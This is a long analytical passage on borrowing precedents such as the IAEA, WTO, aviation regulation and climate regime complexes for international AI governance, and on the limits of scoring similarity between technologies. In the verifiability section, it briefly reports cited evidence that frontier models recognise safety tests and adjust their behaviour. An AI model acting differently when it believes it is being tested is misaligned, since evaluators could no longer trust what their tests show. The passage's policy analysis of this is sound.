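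Klein and Patrick complain in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people who list governance precedents for AI seldom examine them in detail. The WTO shows why they should. Its binding rulings look attractive, but its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

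### What happened when states broke the rules

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements more closely, covering each one's purpose, core powers and governance structure, and a case of suspected non-compliance with each.

| Arrangement and purpose | Core powers | Who decides | Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA: prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, promote peaceful use | Inspects and reports to the UN Security Council | Board of 35 states, with 13 seats for those advanced in nuclear technology | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
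| START treaties: cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites, data exchange | Both states, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW): eliminate chemical weapons | Routine and short-notice inspections | Council of 41 states, usually by two-thirds majority | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
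| Wassenaar Arrangement: coordinate export controls | Shared control lists, no inspections | All members, by consensus | Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates |
| Biological Weapons Convention: ban biological weapons | States report on themselves | Conferences of member states | Secret Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff |

The last column is the most useful because it shows which parts of an institution kept working when a state defied the rules. Vermeer's table has no equivalent.

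Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they contrast the IAEA and OPCW, which have inspectors, with the biological convention, which has none. But an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's nuclear programme, just as defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. IAEA inspectors could then go to Iran and confirm the violations, which led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal, while nobody had the power to do the same under the biological convention. In these two cases, inspection was mainly useful for following up tips, which is a reason to add whistleblower protection to the functions that an AI regime needs. Two cases can't show how much cheating inspections deter, since the table doesn't include violations that states decided against.

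The cases are less encouraging about enforcement. The IAEA and OPCW can refer serious violations to the Security Council but cannot impose economic sanctions themselves. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, yet Russian vetoes protected Syria in the Council. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia can block changes to the control lists. The other members have no formal way to expel it and have had to coordinate some controls outside the arrangement.

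### Schiff's split verdict

The political scientist Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, gives different answers for different parts of governance. Schiff compares four fields on five dimensions, condensed here:

| Dimension | Aviation | Climate | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | High, with local implementation | Low, with shared responsibility | Mostly low, with some common logos | Very low |
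| Monitoring and enforcement | Robust and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Minimal and inconsistent | Open code, no formal enforcement |
| Adaptability | Lasting rules, occasional updates | Adaptive | Still adapting | Adaptive |
| Who leads | Governments, with a large industry role | States, companies and civil society | Private sector, with some public standards | Dispersed technical experts |
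| Social scope | Narrow, mainly safety | Emissions plus wider aims | Moderate | Broad |

These rows describe how people govern each field, not how hard it is to govern. The table therefore works better for describing where AI governance is heading than for recommending where it should go, and Schiff uses it mainly for forecasting.

Schiff finds that AI governance is closest to climate governance in how centralised it is, with international bodies agreeing on broad principles and countries deciding the details for themselves. Of the proposed international institutions, those resembling the IPCC have attracted the most support, followed by those for joint research and then those for monitoring. The UN General Assembly has since decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI.

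Monitoring of AI mixes all four models. Strict safety testing backed by large fines resembles aviation regulation, and leaving enforcement to national authorities resembles climate governance. Developers also publish documentation about their models, as open-source software projects do. The growing industry of private auditors is more like organic food certification, where producers can pick a lenient certifier. A single score for AI's similarity to each field would hide these details, including the important question of whether auditors work for the companies they audit.

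### Regime complexes

If AI governance is coming to resemble climate governance, it will not have a single institution in charge. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) describes climate governance as a regime complex, a loosely coupled set of institutions that lies between one integrated system of rules and a scatter of unconnected institutions. A map in a lecture of the same title (Keohane, 2010) includes UN treaties, development bank funds, possible financial regulations and deals between pairs of countries, such as Norway and Indonesia.

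A comprehensive climate regime failed to form partly because governments differ so much in their interest in cutting emissions and their ability to do so. In a regime complex, willing governments can start on a narrow problem without waiting for everyone else. Keohane and Victor argue that such a complex can be better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime, but only if it meets certain standards. A version of their work from Harvard's Belfer Center lists them as coherence, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality. Determinacy means parties can tell what the rules require, and epistemic quality means the rules keep up with the science.

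Overlapping regimes can easily end up working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments eventually amended the protocol, but for years it worked against the aims of another environmental treaty. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this conflict as an example of what can go wrong when no central authority manages overlapping regimes.

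Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations. Political power and efficiency favour a central AI body. The WTO, for instance, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single body would also save small countries and charities from sending experts to dozens of meetings.

Two arguments against centralisation are that it is slow and that a central body has difficulty combining strict rules with wide membership. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. A central body can also be brittle, because a company or government that captures it controls the whole regime.

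The remaining considerations could support either a central body or separate institutions. With several institutions available, governments can "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners also used a new forum to get a ban on landmines when the existing one was too slow. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate without central direction, although the trade agreements that became part of the WTO took decades to merge. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

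Klein and Patrick favor a regime complex more firmly. The four functions they identify are scientific understanding, standards, sharing AI's benefits and collective security. They argue that separate institutions can make progress on all four at once, that each can have the members its task requires, and that governments can begin without a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and more room for rivals such as the United States and China to set up competing bodies. Their Carnegie Endowment paper treats cyberspace as a warning because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

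The case for starting without a treaty is much stronger for shared safety standards than for limits on racing, where a state that keeps a voluntary promise could lose a great deal if its rival does not. A regime complex may also fail to solve the problem even if it is the best arrangement available. Keohane and Victor themselves saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

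### A design for frontier training runs

The dependencies between functions are easier to see in a complete design. This one is for frontier training runs and pairs each function with a precedent.

| Function | Precedent | What it needs from the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | IPCC | Test results from researchers and inspectors |
| Standards | ICAO | Findings about which capabilities are dangerous |
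| Inspection | IAEA | A standard to check against, and someone to act on violations |
| Sanction | Flight bans on countries without ICAO certification | Inspection findings that other states believe |
| Access | IAEA fuel bank | Security rules and inspections for recipients |
| Joint research | CERN | Access to companies' models |

Suppose the scientific panel finds that some new models can break into corporate networks. The standards body then requires developers to test for this ability before releasing a model, and an inspector finds that a company skipped the test. The inspector would have no basis for calling this a violation if there were no standard, and the company could ignore the finding if there were no sanction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the same argument about limits on computing power, and adds that enforcement without verification encourages secret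 evasion.

The IAEA's route to sanctions would not work well for AI. Its inspectors' findings go to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto penalties against themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest an alternative from aviation, in which states refuse AI imports from countries that the standards body has not certified. This avoids the veto and gives companies that sell abroad a strong reason to comply. But it would have little effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing, and customs officers cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

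One weak part can make the whole arrangement much less effective. In an invented example, the standard covers 80 per cent of dangerous training runs, inspectors detect 80 per cent of those, and penalties follow in 80 per cent of the detected cases, so about 51 per cent of dangerous runs end in a penalty. If vetoes mean that only 10 per cent of detected cases are penalised, the total falls to about 6 per cent, and perfect inspectors would raise it only to 8 per cent. A government in that position should work on penalties before spending more on inspectors.

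The fuel bank stores uranium that a buyer would have to enrich much further to make a bomb. A general-purpose AI model has no similar safety margin, since the version that helps defend a network may also help attack one. The access body could let members use models remotely without giving them the weights, but the host country could then cut them off, as the American order of June 2026 did to Anthropic's foreign users. A fuel bank is attractive mainly because it protects buyers against a political cut-off, so remote access would also depend on some guarantee of supply.

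The parts would also have to work at compatible speeds. The IPCC takes several years to complete each assessment, while AI standards may need revision within months. Ho and colleagues suggest that less formal scientific panels might keep up better. The IPCC could therefore be a good precedent for assessment on its own but a poor one for assessments that have to inform frequently revised standards.

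In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare whole regimes instead of separate functions. Their three multilateral options are an international monopoly, verified limits on development and use, and non-proliferation combined with norms about use. They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. If so, policymakers would have to choose a kind of regime before deciding how much inspection to borrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to choose, but they identify some policies worthwhile under all three.

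### Resident examiners for AI companies

Banking is a possible precedent for a single function, closely supervising a company from the inside. Some American bank examiners work full-time in the large banks they supervise. An AI developer could give a few staff from a nonprofit evaluator similar access, under an agreement that lets the developer remove trade secrets from their reports but not block publication.

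The arrangement would borrow the examiners' closeness to the business, which is valuable when outsiders can see so little, but not their authority. American bank examiners check banks against legal standards on behalf of public regulators, which can order changes or impose fines. A bank cannot send the examiners away. The evaluators would work for a nonprofit, which cannot impose fines, and would be there only because the company had agreed to have them.

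Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators could publish their findings. Regulators generally keep examination reports on individual banks confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run. For the evaluators, bad publicity might partly substitute for a sanction. How well this worked would depend on whether customers, investors and governments responded.

### Can a partial fit be wrong?

A sceptic could object that no evidence can count against a partial-fit verdict. If an AI inspectorate succeeds, the verdict's supporters can say that AI resembled nuclear technology in that respect, and if the inspectorate fails, they can say that this was one of the differences. The objection is fair against a claim as vague as "AI is partly like aviation", which rules out almost nothing.

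A testable verdict must specify the function, the unit of analysis and the feature that is supposed to make the borrowed part work. It should also specify in advance what result would count against it, and by when. The test is much more informative if a rival precedent implies a different result.

Resident evaluators at an AI company would provide such a test, comparing bank supervision with organic certification as precedents. If the arrangement works like bank supervision, the evaluators should keep their access and their right to publish after a seriously critical report. If it works more like organic certification, the company might narrow their access or turn to a more lenient evaluator. An observer could check which happens within two years. If no critical report appeared in that time, the result would be harder to interpret, because the evaluators might have found nothing serious or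 might have held back.

Regime complexes are harder to test, since almost any collection of institutions can qualify as one. Cihon and colleagues propose monitoring whether the institutions' rules conflict and whether the institutions coordinate and act to fill gaps. They suggest using expert surveys, maps of the links between institutions, and software that compares official texts. They do not say how much conflict would be too much, so anyone using their method would need to set a threshold first. A natural first case would be AI-enabled cyberwarfare, one of the gaps they named in 2020.

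Keohane and Victor's climate forecasts show how wording affects whether a forecast can be checked. They expected efforts to build a comprehensive regime to fail. Four years later, nearly every country backed the Paris Agreement, but states choose their own targets under it, so critics and defenders of the forecast could disagree about whether the agreement is comprehensive. Their doubts about the two-degree limit are much easier to check against emissions and temperatures. A similarly checkable forecast for AI might give the number of frontier models that developers will release each year without the required safety tests.

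## Objections to scoring similarity at all

Readers can test a claim that a precedent partly fits AI only if its author names the feature that is supposed to make the borrowed institution work. Many comparisons of AI with earlier technologies go from a list of similarities to a recommendation without naming that feature. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972), and he thought such lists prove very little.

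Counting matches in a matrix relies on the idea that things are more alike the more properties they share. Goodman objected that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. He also rejected two simpler definitions of similarity, because requiring only one shared property makes everything similar to everything else, and requiring all properties to be shared means no two things are similar.

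### Four technologies and sixteen classes

Satosi Watanabe proved a result of this kind in the 1960s and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans. A very small matrix shows how that could be true:

| Technology | Scarce physical input? | States led early development? | Same answer to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
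| Frontier AI | Yes | No | No |
| Encryption | No | Yes | No |
| Open-source software | No | No | Yes |

Without the last column, some pairs look closer than others. Nuclear technology matches frontier AI on one feature and open-source software on none. Adding the last column makes every pair match on exactly one feature.

Logic alone cannot rule out the "same answer" column on the grounds that it only combines the other two. Someone who started with "same answer" and "states led" could construct "scarce input" from them, because a technology needs a scarce input exactly when its entries in those two columns agree. People reject "same answer" because they think scarce inputs matter for governance and the combination does not, a judgement that has to come from outside the table.

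The full theorem uses every possible yes-or-no feature. Each feature picks out a class, made up of the technologies that have it. Since each of the four technologies can be in or out, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes, counting the empty one. Nuclear technology and frontier AI appear together in exactly four of them:

- nuclear technology and frontier AI alone
- those two and encryption
- those two and open-source software
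- all four technologies

The other five pairs also share four classes each. A class that contains both members of a pair can include or exclude each of the remaining two technologies, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. With n technologies, each pair shares 2^(n−2) classes. Counting differences doesn't help either, since for every pair, exactly eight classes contain one member but not the other.

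Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds this conclusion "barely believable" and looks for a premise to reject. One option is to count only genuine properties and exclude those made with words like "or" and "not". But Blumson argues that on an influential version of this by the philosopher David Armstrong, each thing would have at most one property, so no two different things would resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

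Goodman had also considered weighting features by importance, but objected that importance changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold clear liquids and a third holds a red one. The clear liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is dyed water, so a thirsty person would group it with the clear water.

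Forecasts from precedents have the same weakness, because whatever happens to AI governance will resemble some precedent in some way. Similarly, points on a graph that fall on a straight line also fall on countless curves, so the next point will continue some pattern wherever it lands.

These arguments seriously weaken the claim that AI is simply most like nuclear technology. They matter much less to someone who, like the thirsty person, has a definite purpose. Goodman also observed that naming the shared property makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that AI and nuclear technology are similar in needing scarce inputs means only that both need scarce inputs. This hardly matters for policy, because a government can restrict a scarce input without deciding what AI is like.

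### Weighing likenesses against differences

In practice, people's judgements of similarity are fairly orderly. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked one group to list the features of twelve vehicles and another to rate how similar the vehicles were. The numbers of shared and unshared features together correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he accounted for how often people mentioned each feature. At least for vehicles, people seem to roughly agree on which features matter.

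Tversky's contrast model describes how they combine those features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features a and b share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The weights θ, α and β set how much each term counts. Tversky meant the model to describe how people judge similarity, so it doesn't specify which weights they ought to use.

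Changing the weights can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, AI and nuclear technology share six features and differ on six, while AI and banking share two and differ on one. All the features are equally prominent, and α and β, the weights on differences, are both 1. If θ, the weight on shared features, is 2, nuclear technology scores 2 × 6 − 6 = 6 and banking scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so nuclear technology is the closer match. If θ is 0.5, the scores are −3 and 0, and banking is closer.

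Tversky found that people can judge the same pair of countries both more similar and more different than another pair. When he asked students which pair was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked a different group which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more likenesses and more differences, and people pay more attention to likenesses when the question is about similarity. This might be partly why people often compare AI to nuclear technology and critics often object that the two are too different.

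Similarity judgments also depend on the other items on the list. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent picked Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60. Tversky attributed this to people giving more weight to features that help them sort the set in front of them.

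A written matrix with fixed columns and weights offers some protection against this, because adding a precedent cannot change AI's score against the others. The protection is weaker when an author chooses the columns by looking at what the precedents have in common, as Vermeer did, because adding a precedent can then lead to new columns.

People also treat the two sides of a comparison differently. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Tversky suggests that people concentrate on the first thing named, so its distinctive features count for more (α is larger than β). "AI is like nuclear technology" would therefore emphasize what AI does that nuclear technology doesn't. Someone who wants to borrow a nuclear institution may instead need to focus on what nuclear technology has and AI lacks, because the institution may depend on it.

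The critique *On the similarity of features* argues that nobody can fix the features in advance, because people identify features by judging similarity. For example, to write "yes" for both uranium and chips in the "scarce physical input" column, an author must already have decided that they are scarce in the same relevant sense.

### Features connected to the conclusion

Philosophers of science reply to Goodman that an analogy needs to support a particular conclusion, not measure overall similarity, and that only some likenesses bear on that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

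The philosopher Mary Hesse would call these likenesses horizontal relations, because they run from one case to the other. Vertical relations are the connections within each case, such as any effect a moon has on a planet's ability to support life. Reid's list is persuasive only to the extent that vertical relations exist. Hesse required that these relations be causal and that the second case not be known to lack anything essential.

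The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal requirement as too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal might attract lightning too. These similarities gave him a reason to run the experiment even though he had no causal explanation. A matrix could similarly identify a precedent worth investigating, even if it doesn't show how likely a borrowed policy is to work.

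According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, a good analogy depends on shared systems of relations more than on shared isolated attributes. The solar system is a helpful model of the atom because, in both, smaller bodies circle a central one that attracts them. The sun's heat and colour are irrelevant. In a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, high cost is an isolated attribute. An example of a system of relations is that every developer needs an input that only a few suppliers make, so governments can stop a developer by withholding it. If developers could do without the input, governments could not stop them this way, even if it still had only a few suppliers.

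Paul Bartha, another philosopher, asks for a clear connection in the first case between the shared features and the conclusion, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the second case. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* argues that Bartha's criteria rely on ambiguous terms such as "essential" and "critical", and that he doesn't show how to combine the criteria into a precise result. Bartha (2020) agrees that analogical reasoning has no universal formula.

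For a matrix, this means that the author should state the conclusion first and then defend every column. Suppose the conclusion is that international inspectors could monitor frontier training runs much as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants:

| Feature of nuclear technology | How it helps inspectors | Does the connection hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons need fissile material | They can measure the material and notice if some is missing | Partly: they can count chips, but the count does not show what ran on them |
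| Few other military or civilian uses | Their visits expose few unrelated secrets | Weakly: one data centre may serve many customers |
| It began with a scientific breakthrough | No obvious connection | Irrelevant, so the column should go |

Hatz lists a shared origin in scientific breakthroughs among the similarities that authors commonly cite. The similarity is real, but a government can't learn anything about inspections from it. Matches on danger or strategic importance also can't make up for a connection that fails.

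The middle column is the hardest to fill in, because its entries are claims about why nuclear inspections worked. Vaynman and Volpe could check their dimensions against many weapons, but an author who studies only the IAEA has just one case. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, raise the same concern about their own nuclear case.

### How institutions were negotiated

Critics of the nuclear comparison sometimes say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Political, legal and technical negotiations produced the line. Giving nuclear technology a "yes" for clear boundaries in a matrix would treat the outcome of those negotiations as a property of the technology.

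Röhrlich also argues that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA offered to share civilian technology while limiting the spread of weapons. It was also an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, to draw public attention away from its military side, and to shape the new world order. A column headed "inspections" leaves out these aims, although they may explain why governments accepted inspections.

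*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also places the 1975 Asilomar meeting in a longer history, and treats the scientists' self-restraint as a small part of a much larger process. In June 1976, on the evening the American government announced its guidelines for DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the work at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The ordinance that followed in February 1977 went beyond the federal requirements by adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

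Scoring this precedent as "voluntary norms among scientists" would leave out the residents, the city council and the threatened ban. That could make self-regulation look more successful than it was, which matters when judging whether AI developers can regulate themselves.

Static features can also hide how rivals respond to one another. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and some did. The Issues in Science and Technology essay recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. A "yes" for secrecy in the matrix would not show that the secrecy had alerted a rival.

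A defender of matrices could add columns for what each party gained, who threatened whom and how long the talks took. Wasil and colleagues did something similar when they recorded what happened after states broke the rules. It is harder to capture the order of events or the chance that a different mayor would have let the matter drop. But historians compare cases too. The essay compares the DNA story with nuclear secrecy and the lie detector to identify realistic options for AI, while denying that any of the three is a perfect analogy. Röhrlich's claim that states adopt what they can agree on is a generalisation that other cases could support or weaken.

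### Lessons from a very different technology

Hatz's review of 43 works is the best evidence on how researchers use a precedent that fits badly. The works fall into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The review mainly finds that researchers often draw lessons from nuclear technology that do not require it to be closely similar to AI.

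One use of a precedent is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, neither power tries to dominate with superintelligence because the other could attack its AI infrastructure.

A second use is to give warnings. Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because close rivals would probably leave them little time.

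Researchers also use nuclear history to widen the range of policies that people will consider. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, so Emery-Xu and colleagues can point to a precedent when they propose international control of AI.

These uses need different amounts of similarity. Citing the fact that governments once discussed international control requires no similarity between the technologies. Ord's warning needs a connection of the kind Hesse described, since it assumes that AI secrets will leak roughly as nuclear ones did. That could be true even if the two technologies differ in almost every other respect. The concept of mutual deterrence is useful for asking whether AI rivals could disable each other's projects, but the prediction that they would hold back depends on the answer.

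The review reports what researchers have concluded but does not show whether they were right. It also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how often someone studied nuclear history and found nothing useful.

### Which matrices the objections defeat

Goodman's and Watanabe's objections are decisive against using a matrix to count matches across loosely chosen features and pick the precedent with the highest total as the best model. Vermeer's perfect match between frontier AI and nuclear technology on four features is such a result, because another defensible set of features could favor a different precedent. Vermeer's conditional rules are less vulnerable to these objections. "Physical assets that governments can control" is obviously connected to inspections, although the connection for "dual use" would need explaining.

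The Tragedy Index measures how difficult a problem is, not how similar it is to another, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The index's five conditions also come from a theory of why cooperation fails. The theorem would apply if someone took equal scores to mean that two problems are alike. For example, bank runs and climate change have the same score, but deposit insurance is not a model for cutting emissions.

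Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions best meet the demand for relevance, because their theory explains how each one makes inspections harder. Vaynman and Volpe also address part of the historians' objection by scoring some technologies twice, as those technologies changed. The regime databases also include negotiators' skill and the balance of power, but the model of change within regimes still missed every decline. This suggests that the historians are right about how much such variables leave out.

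Borrowing separate functions largely avoids Goodman's objection, because it doesn't require judging overall similarity. The historians' objection applies more strongly, since a function may have been acceptable only as part of a larger bargain. Eisenhower offered states civilian nuclear technology along with controls on its military use. An AI agency that copied the inspections but not the offer might be technically sound and still fail to attract the countries it was meant to inspect.

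## How dimensions are defined and scored, and whether scorers agree

Even a column that is relevant to the conclusion is of little use if two careful people would score it differently. Under "verifiability", an analyst thinking of chips in data centres might rate AI as fairly easy to check, while another thinking of dangerous capabilities might rate it as nearly impossible to check. Neither would be wrong, because the heading leaves open what inspectors would be checking.

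### From "verifiability" to a score

Scoring a dimension requires a definition, an indicator, a scale, evidence and a rule for borderline cases. Verifiability, for example, is usually defined in terms of checking compliance with a rule, so the author has to name that rule for each case in the matrix.

The indicator defines what the scorer looks for. Hooghe and Marks (2016), in *Measuring International Authority*, call indicators "rules for disciplined observation in an uncertain observational world". For verifiability, the indicator can be the chance of detecting a serious violation in time. Nuclear inspectors have already defined both "serious" and "in time". The IAEA (2026) aims to detect within one month the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb.

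A scale could run from 0 to 3, where 0 means a chance of detection below 10 per cent, 1 means 10 to 50 per cent, 2 means 50 to 90 per cent, and 3 means more than 90 per cent. Nobody can measure these chances exactly, but two scorers are more likely to mean the same thing by "50 to 90 per cent" than by "fairly high".

Scorers also need to agree on which evidence counts and to record how good it is. Hooghe and Marks flag scores as uncertain when information is thin or contradictory, when the indicator misses some variation, or when coders or sources disagree. Such flags would be useful for AI, where a low score might mean that inspections have failed or that nobody has tried them.

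*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models after training, has two easily adapted rules for borderline cases. Raters who hesitate between neighbouring scores choose the more conservative one, and they assume an adversary rather than a cooperative party. Sometimes an entry should be left unscored, just as the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion about states whose outdated agreements restrict its checks.

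The table applies these steps to three technologies, with two rules for AI. "Good access" means inspectors can routinely enter the relevant sites and see the records. The scores are illustrative judgements.

| | Nuclear technology | Aviation | AI: training runs | AI: dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Declared uranium stays out of weapons | Airliners meet agreed safety standards | No run exceeds a computing limit without permission | No company releases a model that can break into corporate networks unaided |
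| Serious violation | A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium goes missing | An airline flies an aircraft with a dangerous fault it knows about | One unauthorised run | One such release |
| Deadline for detection | One month | Before an accident | Before the run ends | Before the release |
| Main evidence | Measurements and inspection reports | Certificates, maintenance records, aircraft inspections | Chip counts, electricity use, computing logs | Tests of the model |
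| Score with good access | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score with today's access | 3 in most inspected states, 0 at most Iranian facilities | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Aviation gets a 2 because airliners regularly land where foreign inspectors can examine them, but inspectors might miss a fault that an airline hides in its records. Inspectors with access to chips and logs would probably notice a very large AI training run, although a developer might disguise it or split it between sites.

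Dangerous capabilities score lower because a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost also cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour. The score with today's access is 0 because a company that wanted to break the rule could refuse to let outsiders test the model.

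The nuclear score for verifiability also depends on which rule is being checked. Checking that declared uranium stays where it should is much easier than checking that a state has no secret uranium. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. An author who scores nuclear technology as highly verifiable has probably chosen the easier rule without saying so.

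### Features of the problem and features of the regime

The last two rows of the table differ because access depends on what governments have agreed and built. The score with today's access therefore partly reflects the current regime. The score with good access depends mainly on the technology and the available inspection methods, so it is closer to a feature of the problem itself.

Some of the features that make uranium easy or hard to check are physical and don't depend on any treaty. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes between items such as fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, and bulk material such as gas or powder, which they have to measure. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where it is difficult to measure. Other features, such as the inspectors and the duty to report to them, exist only because governments created them.

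Events in Iran show how much the second kind of feature matters. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. Israel and the United States then attacked Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, what it consisted of or where it was. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

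For most Iranian facilities, the score with current access has fallen from 3 to 0, although uranium is no harder to measure than before. Bomb damage explains only part of this drop. The attacks of June 2025 did not affect 13 of Iran's declared facilities, but in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report, inspectors entered only the Bushehr power plant, which accounts for three of the 13.

Confusing the two kinds of feature can make an argument circular, as with the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear technology scores high for verifiability partly because of decades of inspections, so that score cannot fully explain why nuclear governance succeeded.

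The same confusion makes AI look worse. In the table, nuclear technology scores two points higher than AI training runs with today's access but only one point higher with good access, so half the gap exists because nobody has built an inspectorate for AI. For dangerous capabilities, most of the gap remains even with good access. An author should use the same row for every case and should not add both rows to a total, because that would count verifiability twice.

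An indicator that seems technical can still depend on the regime. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition that allows longer detection times in states that the agency has already found to have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A scorer who used permitted detection time as the indicator could therefore rate a state with a good record as less verifiable than one under suspicion.

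One remedy is to have different people score the problem and the institution. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) does this for a random sample of treaties. One group identifies the cooperation problem, such as incentives to cheat, and another answers more than 500 questions about the treaty's design. The separation is incomplete because the first group has to infer the problem partly from the agreement, though it looks only at the agreement's substantive goals and at background research. The *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues 1996) puts the problem and the regime's attributes in different parts of the codebook, but the same experts scored both, and they already knew the regime.

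Regime features are fine in a matrix used to describe institutions, as Schiff's is, but not in one used to predict how hard a new institution will be to build.

### Thirty-six ratings by one person

Rost's study is unusually well documented, so others can see where they would disagree. It rates six arrangements: algorithms that help American courts with sentencing, American regulation of AI medical devices, the European Union's AI Act, the IAEA as a model for AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. Each gets a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions taken from political theory. The IAEA's ratings are:

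| Dimension | Question, in plain words | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could those bound by the decisions accept the reasons for them? | Adequate | States consent, but enforcement is uneven |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Strong | Physical measurements, a governing board, possible UN sanctions |
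| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop what they are governing? | Strained | States can leave the treaty, and vetoes can block action |
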